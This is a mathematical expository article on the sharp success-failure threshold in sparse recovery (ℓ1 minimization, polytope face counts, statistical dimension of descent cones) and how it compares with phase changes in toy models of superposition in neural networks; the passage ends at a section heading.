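# The sharp threshold in sparse recovery, its universality, and phase changes in toy models of superposition

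## Recovering sparse vectors and storing features in few dimensions

Sparse recovery, also known as compressed sensing, is the reconstruction of a vector from fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries. It works only when most of the entries are zero. In medical imaging, for example, Donoho and Tanner (2009) point out in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* that a scanner with the right software could gather the data for an image in a fraction of the usual time. Success depends on the number of measurements and the number of nonzero entries. As the number of nonzero entries increases, recovery goes from almost certain to succeed to almost certain to fail within a narrow range.

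A similar problem arises in neural networks. A network represents properties of its input, called features, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a photograph. A layer with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, yet networks appear to represent many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial features to find out how. They also found sharp boundaries, and asked whether these were connected to the ones in sparse recovery.

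### Sparse recovery

The goal is to recover an unknown vector x with N entries from m measurements, each a weighted sum of those entries. The weights form an m × N matrix A and the results form a vector y, so that y = Ax. Only A and y are known. In *Living on the Edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) take the standard case, in which each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution.

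When m is smaller than N, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Av = 0. Adding any multiple of such a v to x leaves y unchanged, so infinitely many vectors fit the measurements.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Let x list the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and let a point in the plane represent that colour. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) lands there too, because it differs from the dark red by equal amounts of all three colours, which cancel. The point alone therefore doesn't determine the colour. But if we know that at most two of the three colours are present, and none in a negative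 amount, the colour must be the dark red.

In large problems too, 2k measurements are enough to determine a vector x with k nonzero entries, provided no 2k columns of A are linearly dependent. A normally distributed A meets this condition with probability one as long as 2k ≤ m. If two different vectors with k nonzero entries gave the same y, A would send their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so 2k columns of A would be dependent, which contradicts the condition. But no computer can find x by trying every possible set of nonzero positions, since a vector with 10,000 entries, 50 of them nonzero, has about 10¹³⁵ such sets.

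ℓ1 minimization avoids the search. Among all vectors that fit the measurements, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

minimize |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N| subject to Ax = y.

This is a convex problem, and standard software solves it quickly. The colour example shows why minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to give sparse answers. The vectors that fit the point (1/3, 0) are (1/3 + t, t, t) for any number t, and their sum of absolute values is |1/3 + t| + 2|t|. The graph of this sum against t is made of straight segments, so its minimum is at a corner, where at least one entry is zero. Here the minimum is at t = 0, which gives back the dark red. Minimizing the sum of squares instead would give (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), which has no zeros.

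Minimizing the sum of absolute values can also give the wrong answer. Take an equal mixture of red and green, (1/2, 1/2, 0). The candidates are now (1/2 + t, 1/2 + t, t), and the one with the smallest sum is (0, 0, −1/2), a negative amount of blue. This answer is wrong, even though it is sparser than the true mixture. If we also forbid negative amounts, t cannot fall below zero, and the method recovers the correct mixture. Knowing the signs in advance helps in large problems too, so the threshold is higher for vectors with nonnegative entries than for vectors with entries of either sign.

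Amelunxen and colleagues count recovery as successful only if x is the only solution to the minimization. In a computer experiment, they varied k and m for vectors with 100 and 600 entries and ran 50 trials at each setting. For any given k, ℓ1 minimization almost always succeeded with enough measurements and almost always failed with fewer.

To compare problems of different sizes, Donoho and Tanner plot such results against two ratios. The undersampling ratio δ = m/N is the number of measurements per entry, and the sparsity ratio ρ = k/m is the number of nonzero entries per measurement. Both run from 0 to 1, so every problem is a point in a square, with δ on the horizontal axis and ρ on the vertical. For large N, the border between success and failure approaches a fixed curve, the Donoho–Tanner curve, whose position comes from the geometry of polytopes. Since δρ = k/N is fixed for a given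 vector, taking more measurements moves the point right and down along a hyperbola, from the region of failure into the region of success.

### The toy model of superposition

Single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated features, which makes the networks hard to interpret. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, hypothesized that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This hypothesis is hard to check in a real network because nobody knows the true list of features, so Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves.

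Each input is a vector x of N features. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is thus the probability that a feature is active. The network multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows, which gives a hidden vector h = Wx with only m entries. It then tries to rebuild the input from h:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

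The function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets, one per feature. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. Written out for a single feature, the readout is

x'ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term carries the feature's own value. The sum is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ. When feature i is inactive, ReLU removes any negative interference without leaving any error, and a slightly negative bᵢ lets it remove small positive interference too.

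Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²,

where the outer sum runs over inputs and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the experimenter sets. An error on an important feature costs more than the same error on an unimportant one.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing only the m most important features, with no overlap between their directions. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on the density, and each feature is either not stored, stored in a direction perpendicular to the others, or stored in a direction that overlaps with others. Elhage and colleagues distinguish these cases with two numbers. The length ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The overlap Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, is zero if all other stored directions are perpendicular to Wᵢ.

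- A dropped feature has length near zero. The readout ignores the input and returns the feature's average value, which is p/2.
- A superposed feature has appreciable length and overlaps with others.
- A dedicated feature has appreciable length and no overlap, so it has a dimension to itself.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an example of five features of unequal importance stored in two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. When each feature is active with probability 0.2, the network stores four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and drops the fifth. At a probability of 0.1, it stores all five in a pentagon. If only one feature in an opposite pair is active, it causes negative interference in the other's output, which the ReLU sets to zero, so there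 is no error. Errors occur only when both are active, and sparsity makes this rare. At a probability of 0.2, it happens in 4 percent of inputs for a given pair.

### Lining the two problems up

The matrix W corresponds to A, the features are the entries of x, the hidden vector h is the measurement y, and the readout is the decoder. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) take this comparison further. They treat the activity of a whole network layer as linear measurements of a longer sparse vector, and propose recovering that vector with compressed sensing.

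The fit is imperfect, though, and Elhage and colleagues list the main differences. One is the strength of the decoder. ℓ1 minimization can run for as many steps as it needs, whereas the toy model applies a single linear map followed by a cutoff, which is one-step thresholding. Suppose the three colour directions are the columns of W and b is zero. For the dark red, WᵀWx is (1/3, −1/6, −1/6), which ReLU turns into exactly the right answer. For the half-and-half mixture of red and green, the readout is (1/4, 1/4, 0), which has the right colours at half their strength. ℓ1 minimization with nonnegative amounts recovers the same mixture exactly. The two fields also measure success differently. The readout fails at exact recovery, but its squared error in the toy model's loss is only moderate, 1/8 if both colours have importance 1.

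The standard recovery problem also uses a fixed random matrix A that treats all entries alike, whereas W is learned. Training can set whole columns of W to zero so that the remaining features are easier to read. Which columns become zero is influenced by the features' importances, which have no counterpart in the recovery problem.

Compressed sensing describes sparsity by the number k of nonzero entries, while the toy model uses the probability p that a feature is active. This difference matters little when N is large, because the number of active features stays close to its average, pN. Setting k = pN gives ρ = p/δ, which assigns every toy model a point in the δ–ρ square.

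A single case will serve for calculations on both sides: N = 10,000 and k = 50. It comes from Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, who trained toy models with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. The density is p = 0.005. The actual number of active features varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 7. Only m is left free, and the choice of m fixes the position in the square:

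| Hidden dimensions or measurements, m | δ = m/N | ρ = k/m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

The original papers use some of the same letters for different quantities. Donoho and Tanner use n for the number of measurements, while Elhage and colleagues use it for the number of features. Amelunxen and colleagues also use δ differently, as a measure of the size of a cone.

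| Source | Entries or features, N | Measurements or dimensions, m | Nonzero or active, k | Density, p | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donoho and Tanner | N | n | k | – | A |
| Amelunxen and colleagues | d | m | s | – | A |
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | k | 1 − S | W |
| Klindt and colleagues | N | M | K | – | Φ |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | k | p | W |
| Guo and colleagues | n | m | Ē (average) | p | W |

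### The question as Elhage and colleagues left it

Elhage and colleagues noticed that features switch abruptly between being dropped, being stored in superposition and having a dedicated dimension, and they mapped the boundaries for networks with two and three features. They knew that compressed sensing also has sharp boundaries. They wrote that how to connect the two "isn't immediately obvious", because recovery concerns the entire vector while their boundaries concern one component of it. They added, "But the parallel is suspicious," and listed a possible connection among their open questions.

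*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges in its footnotes that "phase change" has two different meanings. The paper uses the phrase for any discontinuous change in the toy model, and a network with two features and one dimension can show one. In compressed sensing, the success rate jumps only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. At any finite size, it falls quickly but smoothly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* proves one link between its toy models and compressed sensing. If a toy model reproduces every vector with k nonzero entries to within a small error, and W has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, then m must be at least a constant times k log(N/k). The proof turns the toy model into a compressed-sensing algorithm and applies a known lower bound to it. With k = pN, the bound becomes a constant times N p log(1/p), so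 at a fixed density p the number of features that fit grows at most in proportion to the number of dimensions.

This bound limits how much superposition there can be, but it does not determine where any boundary lies. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, k log(N/k) is about 265 with natural logarithms, and the unspecified constant could make the real requirement much larger or smaller. Two boundaries can both obey a bound of this form and still be far apart. Checking whether they coincide requires the actual position of each, which can be calculated exactly for sparse recovery using geometry.

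## How counting polytope faces gives the recovery threshold

The vectors with N entries whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a convex solid, the cross-polytope C. For N = 2 it is a square standing on one corner, and for N = 3 it is an octahedron. Its 2N vertices are the vectors with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. ℓ1 minimization is equivalent to expanding a small copy of C around the origin until it touches the set of vectors that fit the measurements. The point where they first touch is the solution.

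The matrix A maps C to a polytope AC with only m dimensions, like the shadow of a solid on a wall. Some faces of C remain faces of AC, and the others end up inside it. The recovery threshold follows from counting how many remain faces.

### From sparse vectors to faces

Scaling x scales y and the solution by the same factor, so it doesn't affect success, and we can assume that the absolute values of x's entries sum to 1. If x has k nonzero entries, it is then a weighted average of k vertices of C, one for each nonzero entry, with the absolute values as weights. For example, (0.7, −0.3, 0) lies on the edge of the octahedron between (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). In general, the k vertices span a face F of dimension k − 1, and x lies in the interior of F because every weight is positive.

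ℓ1 minimization recovers x exactly when the image AF is a face of AC. This assumes that the columns of A are in general position, meaning free of coincidences such as two columns pointing the same way. Gaussian columns meet this condition with probability one.

Suppose first that AF is a face. Then some linear function takes its largest value over AC on AF and nowhere else. Composing this function with A gives a linear function of vectors with N entries, which takes its largest value over C only on F. Now let z be any vector with Az = y whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most 1. Then z lies in C, and the new function has the same value at z as at x, so z lies in F too. A sends the k vertices of F to linearly independent points, so no two points of F have the same image, and z must equal x.

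If AF is not a face, then Ax lies strictly inside AC, so AC also contains a slightly longer vector (1 + ε)Ax, the image of some z in C. The vector z/(1 + ε) fits the measurements, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1/(1 + ε). That is less than the sum for x, so ℓ1 minimization does not return x.

Success therefore depends on the positions and signs of the nonzero entries, but not on their sizes. There are 2ᵏ · (N choose k) such patterns, one for each (k − 1)-dimensional face of C. Writing f_j for the number of j-dimensional faces gives, for any fixed A in general position,

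share of k-sparse patterns recovered = f_{k−1}(AC) / f_{k−1}(C).

Donoho and Tanner state this as a lemma in their 2009 paper. They write f_k instead of f_{k−1}, even though they define f_k as the number of k-dimensional faces. The count in *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension* (Donoho, 2006) confirms that k − 1 is the right index. The difference matters in small examples but disappears for large N, where k/m and (k − 1)/m have the same limit.

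### The shadow of an octahedron

The smallest interesting case has N = 3 and m = 2. The octahedron has 6 vertices and 12 edges, which correspond to the 6 sign patterns with one nonzero entry and the 12 with two. A maps the octahedron onto the convex hull of the three columns of A and their negatives in the plane.

If the shadow is a hexagon, all 6 vertices and 6 of the 12 edges survive, so ℓ1 minimization recovers every 1-sparse vector and half of the 2-sparse patterns. If one column is too short to reach the outline, the shadow is a parallelogram, and only 4 vertices and 4 edges survive. ℓ1 minimization then recovers two thirds of the 1-sparse patterns and one third of the 2-sparse ones. It never recovers a vector with three nonzero entries, because such vectors correspond to triangles, and the outline of a flat shape has only vertices and edges.

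The three colour directions from the earlier example and their negatives form a regular hexagon, with vertices in the order red, minus blue, green, minus red, blue, minus green. Every side joins a positive colour to a negative one, so ℓ1 minimization recovers mixtures of two colours with opposite signs and fails when the signs agree. The segment from red to green passes through the interior of the hexagon. Its midpoint is halfway between the centre and minus blue, which is why ℓ1 minimization returned (0, 0, −1/2) for the equal mixture of red and green.

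For a Gaussian A, the chance of each shape follows from the angles of the octahedron. A sends the vectors on one line through the origin to zero, and this line is equally likely to point in any direction. A vertex is lost, meaning that it lands inside the shadow instead of at a corner, when the parallel line through that vertex enters the octahedron. About 0.108 of all directions from a vertex lead into the octahedron. A line points in two opposite directions, so the chance of losing a given vertex is 0.216, and the average number of lost vertices is 6 × 0.216 = 1.30. The shadow is a parallelogram when two vertices are lost and a hexagon when none are, so the probability of a parallelogram is 1.30 / 2 = 0.65 and that of a hexagon is 0.35.

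The same reasoning works for edges. Adjacent triangles of the octahedron meet at an angle of 109.5 degrees, which is 0.304 of a full turn, so each edge disappears with probability twice that, or 0.608. On average, 4.70 of the 12 edges survive. The average number of surviving vertices is the same, because a polygon has as many sides as corners.

### Adding up the angles

When A removes more than one dimension, the directions with Av = 0 form a subspace of dimension N − m instead of a line. A face disappears if this subspace, drawn through a point inside the face, enters the interior of C. Affentranger and Schneider, and independently Vershik and Sporyshev, found how to express the chance of this through angles. For the cross-polytope, the expected number of lost faces is

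f_{k−1}(C) − E f_{k−1}(AC) = 2 Σ_ℓ Σ_F Σ_G β(F, G) α(G, C), with ℓ = m + 1, m + 3, m + 5, …

Here F runs over the (k − 1)-dimensional faces of C, and G runs over the ℓ-dimensional faces that contain F. The formula involves two kinds of angle:

- The internal angle β(F, G) is the share of directions within G's own ℓ-dimensional space that lead from a point inside F into G.
- The external angle α(G, C) is the share of directions perpendicular to G in which no part of C extends further than G. At the corner of a square, it is 1/4.

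For the octahedron and the plane, ℓ can only be 3. G is then the octahedron itself, which has external angle 1, so the formula reduces to twice the internal angle, as in the calculation above.

Affentranger and Schneider's formula is for random orthogonal projections, but it also holds for Gaussian matrices. A Gaussian matrix acts as a random orthogonal projection followed by an invertible linear map of the m-dimensional space. That map changes the shape of the projected polytope but not which sets of vertices form its faces.

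The cross-polytope is so regular that the sums over F and G collapse. All its faces are simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of the triangle, so β depends only on k and ℓ, and α only on ℓ and N. Dividing by the number of faces gives the expected share of patterns that ℓ1 minimization fails to recover:

lost share = Σ_ℓ 2 · 2^(ℓ+1−k) · (N−k choose ℓ+1−k) · β · α.

The power of two times the binomial coefficient is the number of faces G that contain a given face F. For large N, this number is huge and both angles are tiny, and the threshold depends on which effect is stronger.

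### Where growth and decay balance

With k/N = ρδ and ν = ℓ/N fixed, each factor grows or shrinks exponentially in N. Donoho calculates the three rates for the cross-polytope. The number of faces G grows at the rate

(ν − ρδ) log 2 + (1 − ρδ) H((ν − ρδ)/(1 − ρδ)),

where H(p) = p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy function, which measures how fast binomial coefficients grow.

A direction counts towards the external angle of G if its entries at the ℓ + 1 positions of G have the signs of G and a common absolute value t, and all other entries are no larger than t in absolute value. Drawing the direction from a normal distribution turns the angle into an integral over t:

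α = √((ℓ+1)/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−(ℓ+1)t²) · erf(t)^(N−ℓ−1) dt.

The error function erf(t) is the probability that one of the other entries is below t in absolute value. For large N, the peak of the integrand determines the size of the integral, so the external angle decays at a rate equal to the smallest value of νt² − (1 − ν) log erf(t) over positive t.

For the internal angle, Donoho found a probabilistic form as well. Apart from simple factors, the angle equals the probability density at zero of a normal variable plus a sum of ℓ − k + 1 independent half-normal variables, which are absolute values of normal ones. A sum of many positive numbers is rarely close to zero, which makes the angle small. Its decay rate is

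(ν − ρδ) · ( log 2 + min over y of [ (ℓ/k − 1) y²/2 + Λ*(y) ] ),

where Λ*(y) is the rate at which it becomes unlikely for the average of many half-normal variables to be as low as y.

In the first term of the sum, ℓ is practically m. For example, when δ = 1/2 and ρ = 0.3, the number of faces in that term grows at a rate of 0.818, while the internal and external angles shrink at rates of 0.397 and 0.432. The net rate is about −0.01, so the lost share falls roughly like e^(−0.01N). The threshold for δ = 1/2 is ρ = 0.385, where the growth rate of 0.75 is cancelled by the decay rates of 0.32 and 0.43.

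The rate for the lost share is never positive, even above the threshold, because a share cannot exceed 1. Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Exponential bounds implying construction of compressed sensing matrices*, note that the rate reaches zero only along the threshold curve. This explains why the transition is so sharp. For given N and k, m determines where the sum begins but does not affect its terms. The terms are exponentially small except near one value of ℓ. If m is larger than that value, the sum begins beyond the peak and the lost share is close to 0.

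If m is smaller, the sum includes the peak, and the lost share is close to 1. With fewer than k measurements, no k-sparse pattern can survive, so the sum over all ℓ must be exactly 1. Raising m to a value still below the peak removes only exponentially small terms, so the sum stays close to 1. The threshold is the number of measurements at which the sum begins at the peak.

The theorem for Gaussian matrices took several years to reach its final form. Vershik and Sporyshev had already proved that a threshold exists for the simplex, and Donoho extended the method to the cross-polytope, proving that nearly all faces survive below the curve. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, added that above it the lost share does not vanish, though they claimed only that it stays above some fixed ε. In 2009, Donoho and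 Tanner stated the theorem with both limits. Let A have independent standard normal entries, and let N grow with m = δN and k = ρm. Then there is a curve ρ(δ; C) such that

f_{k−1}(AC) / f_{k−1}(C) → 1 if ρ < ρ(δ; C), and → 0 if ρ > ρ(δ; C).

This is the Donoho–Tanner curve. The rates define it only implicitly, but a computer can solve for it to any accuracy.

### Vectors with nonnegative entries

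If all entries of x are nonnegative and the recovery method uses this fact, the simplex T replaces the cross-polytope. T consists of the nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to 1, and for N = 3 it is a triangle. The same theorem holds with a different curve, ρ(δ; T). The faces of both polytopes are simplices with the same internal angles, so only the counting factor and the external angle change in the calculation.

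The curve for nonnegative vectors is higher, at 0.558 instead of 0.385 when δ = 1/2. To see why, suppose that x is nonnegative and its face survives in AC. Then some linear function is largest over AC only on that face. AT is part of AC and contains the face, so the same function shows that the face survives in AT too. The reverse can fail. In the colour example, the segment from red to green is a side of the triangle formed by the three colours but a diagonal of the hexagon. With a Gaussian matrix, every sign pattern has the same chance of recovery, so knowing that the entries are nonnegative can only raise the average share of patterns recovered.

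The lemma for nonnegative vectors needs a small correction. Suppose A has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). These columns form a triangle with all three as vertices, so by the ratio of face counts, every 1-sparse vector should be recoverable. But (0, 0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0) give the same measurements, and the method returns the second because its entries sum to only 0.8. The simplex describes the problem exactly if the measurements also include the sum or average of the entries. Tanner's *Phase Transitions of the Regular Polytopes and Cone* attaches this condition to one version of the problem. Without this extra measurement, the polytope needs the origin as an additional vertex, but this does not change the threshold for large N.

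### Almost every vector or every vector

The Donoho–Tanner curve is the weak threshold, below which ℓ1 minimization can still fail on a vanishing share of k-sparse vectors. The strong threshold is the sparsity up to which ℓ1 minimization recovers every k-sparse vector with the same matrix A, so AC must keep every (k − 1)-dimensional face of C.

That condition is much harder to meet because there are so many faces. With N = 10,000 and k = 50, the cross-polytope has about 10¹⁵⁰ of them. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ disappears, about 10⁵⁰ are lost, and the vectors on them can't be recovered. The calculation of the strong threshold therefore uses the expected number of lost faces instead of their share. This adds the growth rate of the total number of faces, ρδ log 2 + H(ρδ), to the rate for the share. Unlike the rate for the share, the combined rate can become positive, and the strong threshold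 is where it changes sign. At δ = 1/2 this happens at ρ = 0.089, where the growth rate of the counts, 1.19, equals the sum of the rates at which the angles shrink, 0.76 and 0.43.

Below the strong threshold, the expected number of lost faces tends to zero, and so does the probability of losing any face, since it is at most the expected number. Above the threshold, the expected number grows without limit. This does not prove that a typical matrix loses a face, because a few matrices that lose very many faces could account for the average, so Donoho calls his strong curve a lower bound. In their 2008 paper, Donoho and Tanner state the stronger result that the probability of keeping all faces tends to zero above the curve.

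The gap between the two thresholds is large. For δ = 0.1, *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* (Donoho and Tanner, 2006) gives a weak threshold of 0.188 and a strong threshold of 0.049. With 10,000 entries and 1,000 measurements, the method should therefore recover almost every vector with up to 188 nonzero entries, but it should recover every vector only if they have at most 48. As δ approaches 1, the weak threshold rises to 1 and the strong one only to 0.168.

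The relevant threshold depends on how the nonzero entries arise. In Donoho and Tanner's example, k numbers in a message are corrupted, and the vector of errors is the sparse vector to recover. If the errors fall in random places with random signs, the weak threshold applies. If an opponent who knows A chooses the errors, recovery is assured only below the strong threshold. The features in the toy model are active at random and never negative, so the corresponding curve is the weak threshold for nonnegative vectors.

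Donoho also studies an intermediate condition, where recovery must work for almost every choice of positions and every choice of signs at those positions. He compares the expected number of lost faces with the number of position sets, which grows at the rate H(ρδ). The resulting bound tends to 0.352 as δ approaches 1.

### Neighborly polytopes

Geometers had studied the condition behind the strong threshold, which they call central neighborliness. A polytope is k-neighborly if every k of its vertices span a face. In a polytope that is symmetric about the origin, opposite vertices cannot share a face, so central k-neighborliness requires only that every k vertices with no opposite pair among them span a face. A matrix A in general position recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if AC keeps all 2N vertices and is centrally k-neighborly.

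In three dimensions, most pairs of vertices of a polytope with many vertices are joined by a diagonal through the inside, but in four or more dimensions every pair can be joined by an edge. Points on the moment curve (t, t², …, tᵐ) span a polytope in which every set of up to m/2 vertices forms a face, no matter how many points there are. If these points are the columns of A, and the sum of the entries is known, the measurements determine every nonnegative vector with up to m/2 nonzero entries. The strong threshold of a Gaussian matrix for nonnegative vectors is far lower, at about 0.133m nonzero entries for δ = 1/2. A carefully designed matrix can therefore guarantee recovery of all nonnegative vectors with many more nonzero entries than a random one can.

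For vectors with entries of either sign, there is much less room for improvement. Linial and Novik (2006), in *How neighborly can a centrally symmetric polytope be?*, proved that the largest possible k is of order m/(1 + log(N/m)). Gaussian matrices already achieve this order, so no other matrix can improve on them by more than a constant factor.

### When measurements are few

The case of small δ, with far fewer measurements than entries, is the most useful one in applications. There the thresholds have simple approximations, which Donoho and Tanner derived in 2005:

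| Threshold | Entries of either sign | Nonnegative entries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 / (2 log(1/δ)) | 1 / (2 log(1/δ)) |
| Strong | 1 / (2e log(1/(δ√π))) | 1 / (2e log(1/(2δ√π))) |

All logarithms are natural. For small δ, recovering every vector allows fewer nonzero entries than recovering almost every vector, by a factor that approaches e (about 2.718). Requiring the entries to be nonnegative does not change the leading term. This is plausible because the cross-polytope has 2N vertices and the simplex has N, and a factor of two inside a logarithm matters little when N/m is large.

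Written in terms of measurements, the weak threshold becomes

m ≈ 2k log(N/m).

For N = 10,000 and k = 50, this gives about 340 measurements, a few percent below the value from the exact curve.

A rough calculation shows where the factor 2 log comes from. A face with given positions and signs survives if some vector λ with m entries has inner product +1 or −1, matching the sign, with each column at the k nonzero positions, and inner product smaller than 1 in absolute value with every other column. If the columns have length about 1 and k is much smaller than m, the shortest λ that satisfies the k equations has length about √k. Its inner products with the other columns are normally distributed with standard deviation √(k/m), and the largest of about N such products is close to √(k/m) · √(2 log N). This is below 1 if m is larger than 2k log N, which is 921 in the example. Other choices of λ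 do better, and the exact calculation, which allows all of them, reduces log N to log(N/m) and the required m to about 340.

The approximation for the weak threshold is already good at moderate δ. At δ = 0.1, it gives 0.217, while the exact values are 0.188 for entries of either sign and 0.241 for nonnegative entries. The approximation for the strong threshold converges slowly. At the same δ, for entries of either sign, it gives 0.106, more than twice the exact value of 0.049. Anyone who used it to choose the number of measurements would take far too few.

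The theorem assumes that m grows in proportion to N, which excludes problems where m/N shrinks as N grows. Donoho and Tanner proved that the guarantees below the curves still hold in that case if log N becomes small compared with m. They also tested the weak threshold on random projections with N = 10,000 and between 10 and 100 measurements, running 200 trials at each setting. For both kinds of vector, the change from success to failure closely followed the calculated curves.

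To guarantee recovery at a given size, a limit for large N is not enough, and Donoho and Tanner provided explicit bounds in 2008. If k/m is a fraction θ below the weak threshold, the expected lost share is less than

0.31 · N³(N + 2)³ · exp(−mθ²Ω),

where Ω depends on δ and is at least 1/4. For N = 10,000 and m = 1,000, the factor in front of the exponential is about 10²³, so θ has to be large before the bound becomes useful. It guarantees an expected failure rate of one in 10¹⁵ for up to 86 nonzero entries, less than half of the limiting value of 188. The bound for the strong threshold contains θ instead of θ² and is much tighter. With a probability of at least one half, a random matrix of this size recovers every vector with up to 45 nonzero entries, close to the limiting value of 48.

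## A formula for the threshold and its value in numbers

Counting faces defines the Donoho–Tanner curve only implicitly, as the place where three exponential rates cancel. Amelunxen and colleagues derived the same curve by calculating how often a random subspace hits a cone. Their method leads to a formula that can be evaluated with just a table of the normal distribution, and it also gives an upper bound on the width of the transition at a finite size.

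### Directions that lower the sum

Every vector that fits the measurements has the form x + v, where v is in the null space of A, meaning Av = 0. For a Gaussian matrix, the null space has dimension N − m. ℓ1 minimization fails if, for some nonzero v in the null space, x + v has a sum of absolute values no larger than that of x. The sum is a convex function, so if a step v from x does not raise it, shorter steps in the same direction do not raise it either. So only the direction of v matters, and the directions in which a small enough step does not raise the sum form the descent cone of x.

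A small step v changes the absolute value of a nonzero entry xᵢ with sign sᵢ by sᵢvᵢ, and that of a zero entry by |vᵢ|. The descent cone therefore consists of all v with

Σ (over nonzero xᵢ) sᵢvᵢ + Σ (over zero xᵢ) |vᵢ| ≤ 0.

Recovery succeeds exactly when the null space meets this cone only at the origin.

In the colour example, the null space is the line through (1, 1, 1). For the dark red (1/3, 0, 0), the left side of the condition is 3 for v = (1, 1, 1) and −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 for v = (−1, −1, −1). Neither direction is in the cone, so recovery succeeds. For the equal mixture of red and green, v = (−1, −1, −1) gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the line enters the cone and recovery fails. If the method forbids negative amounts, vectors in the cone must also satisfy vᵢ ≥ 0 wherever xᵢ is zero. This excludes (−1, −1, −1), so recovery succeeds.

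### The statistical dimension

The null space of a Gaussian matrix is equally likely to point in any direction. Two subspaces in general position share a line exactly when their dimensions add up to more than N, so if the cone were a subspace, it would be easy to tell whether it meets the null space. Amelunxen and colleagues therefore looked for a number that could take the place of dimension in this test when one of the two sets is a cone.

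The statistical dimension D of a cone is the average squared length of the point in the cone nearest to a random vector z with N independent standard normal entries. For a j-dimensional subspace, the nearest point has j independent standard normal coordinates, so D = j. For the cone of vectors with nonnegative entries, the nearest point is z with its negative entries replaced by zero. This halves the squared length on average, so D = N/2.

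The descent cone has flat faces, and the nearest point always lies in the interior of one of them. Let v_j be the probability that this face has dimension j. Then D is also the average of j, and the exact probability of failure with m measurements is

2 (v_{m+1} + v_{m+3} + v_{m+5} + …).

This is the sum from the face-counting derivation in another form, with 2v_ℓ as the term for dimension ℓ.

In the octahedron example, where the vector has one nonzero entry out of three, v₀ to v₃ are 0.167, 0.392, 0.333 and 0.108, and D = 1.38. With one measurement, the probability of failure is 2 × 0.333 = 2/3. This is easy to check, because ℓ1 minimization then attributes everything to the entry with the largest absolute weight, which is the right one a third of the time. With two measurements, the probability of failure is 2 × 0.108 = 0.216, the chance of losing a vertex of the octahedron. Recovery therefore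 usually fails with one measurement, which is below D, and usually succeeds with two.

### Why the transition is sharp

For large N, almost all of the probability lies near j = D. Amelunxen and colleagues prove this for every convex cone, using the classical spherical Steiner formula. According to this formula, if you project a random unit vector onto the cone, its squared length has the same distribution as if you had picked a dimension j with probability v_j and projected the vector onto a j-dimensional subspace. In high dimensions, the squared length is almost always close to D/N for the cone and j/N for the subspace, so the two distributions can agree only if j is almost always close to D.

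The threshold therefore lies near m = D. The v_j with even j add up to 1/2, and so do those with odd j. If m is well below D, the failure sum includes nearly all of one of these halves, and doubling it gives a failure probability close to 1. If m is well above D, the sum includes almost none of either half, so the probability is close to 0. The cone behaves like a subspace of dimension D, which shares a line with the null space when D + (N − m) > N, or equivalently when m < D.

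For any tolerance η between 0 and 1, Amelunxen and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − η if m ≥ D + a√N, and at most η if m ≤ D − a√N, where a = √(8 log(4/η)). The width of the transition in m is therefore at most of order √N, and as a share of N it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. With 100 times as many entries, the bound on the width along the δ axis is ten times smaller. A sharper version of the theorem gives a width of order √D or √(N − D), whichever is smaller, so the transition is especially narrow for very sparse and very dense vectors.

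Experiments agree with the predicted location even for small N. For ℓ1 minimization with N = 100, the curve m = D nearly coincides with the line of 50 percent success. The theorem also holds for other convex functions in place of the sum of absolute values. In one test, the method started with an unordered list of a vector's 100 entries and used random measurements to recover their order. The predicted threshold was 94.81 measurements, and the observed midpoint was 95.17.

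Amelunxen and colleagues say they were the first to prove the jump from certain success to certain failure that Donoho and Tanner had stated in 2009. They consider the existence and exact location of the strong threshold open when k grows in proportion to N, and they note that the mathematician Mihailo Stojnic improved Donoho's lower bound for some sparsities.

### From the cone to a formula

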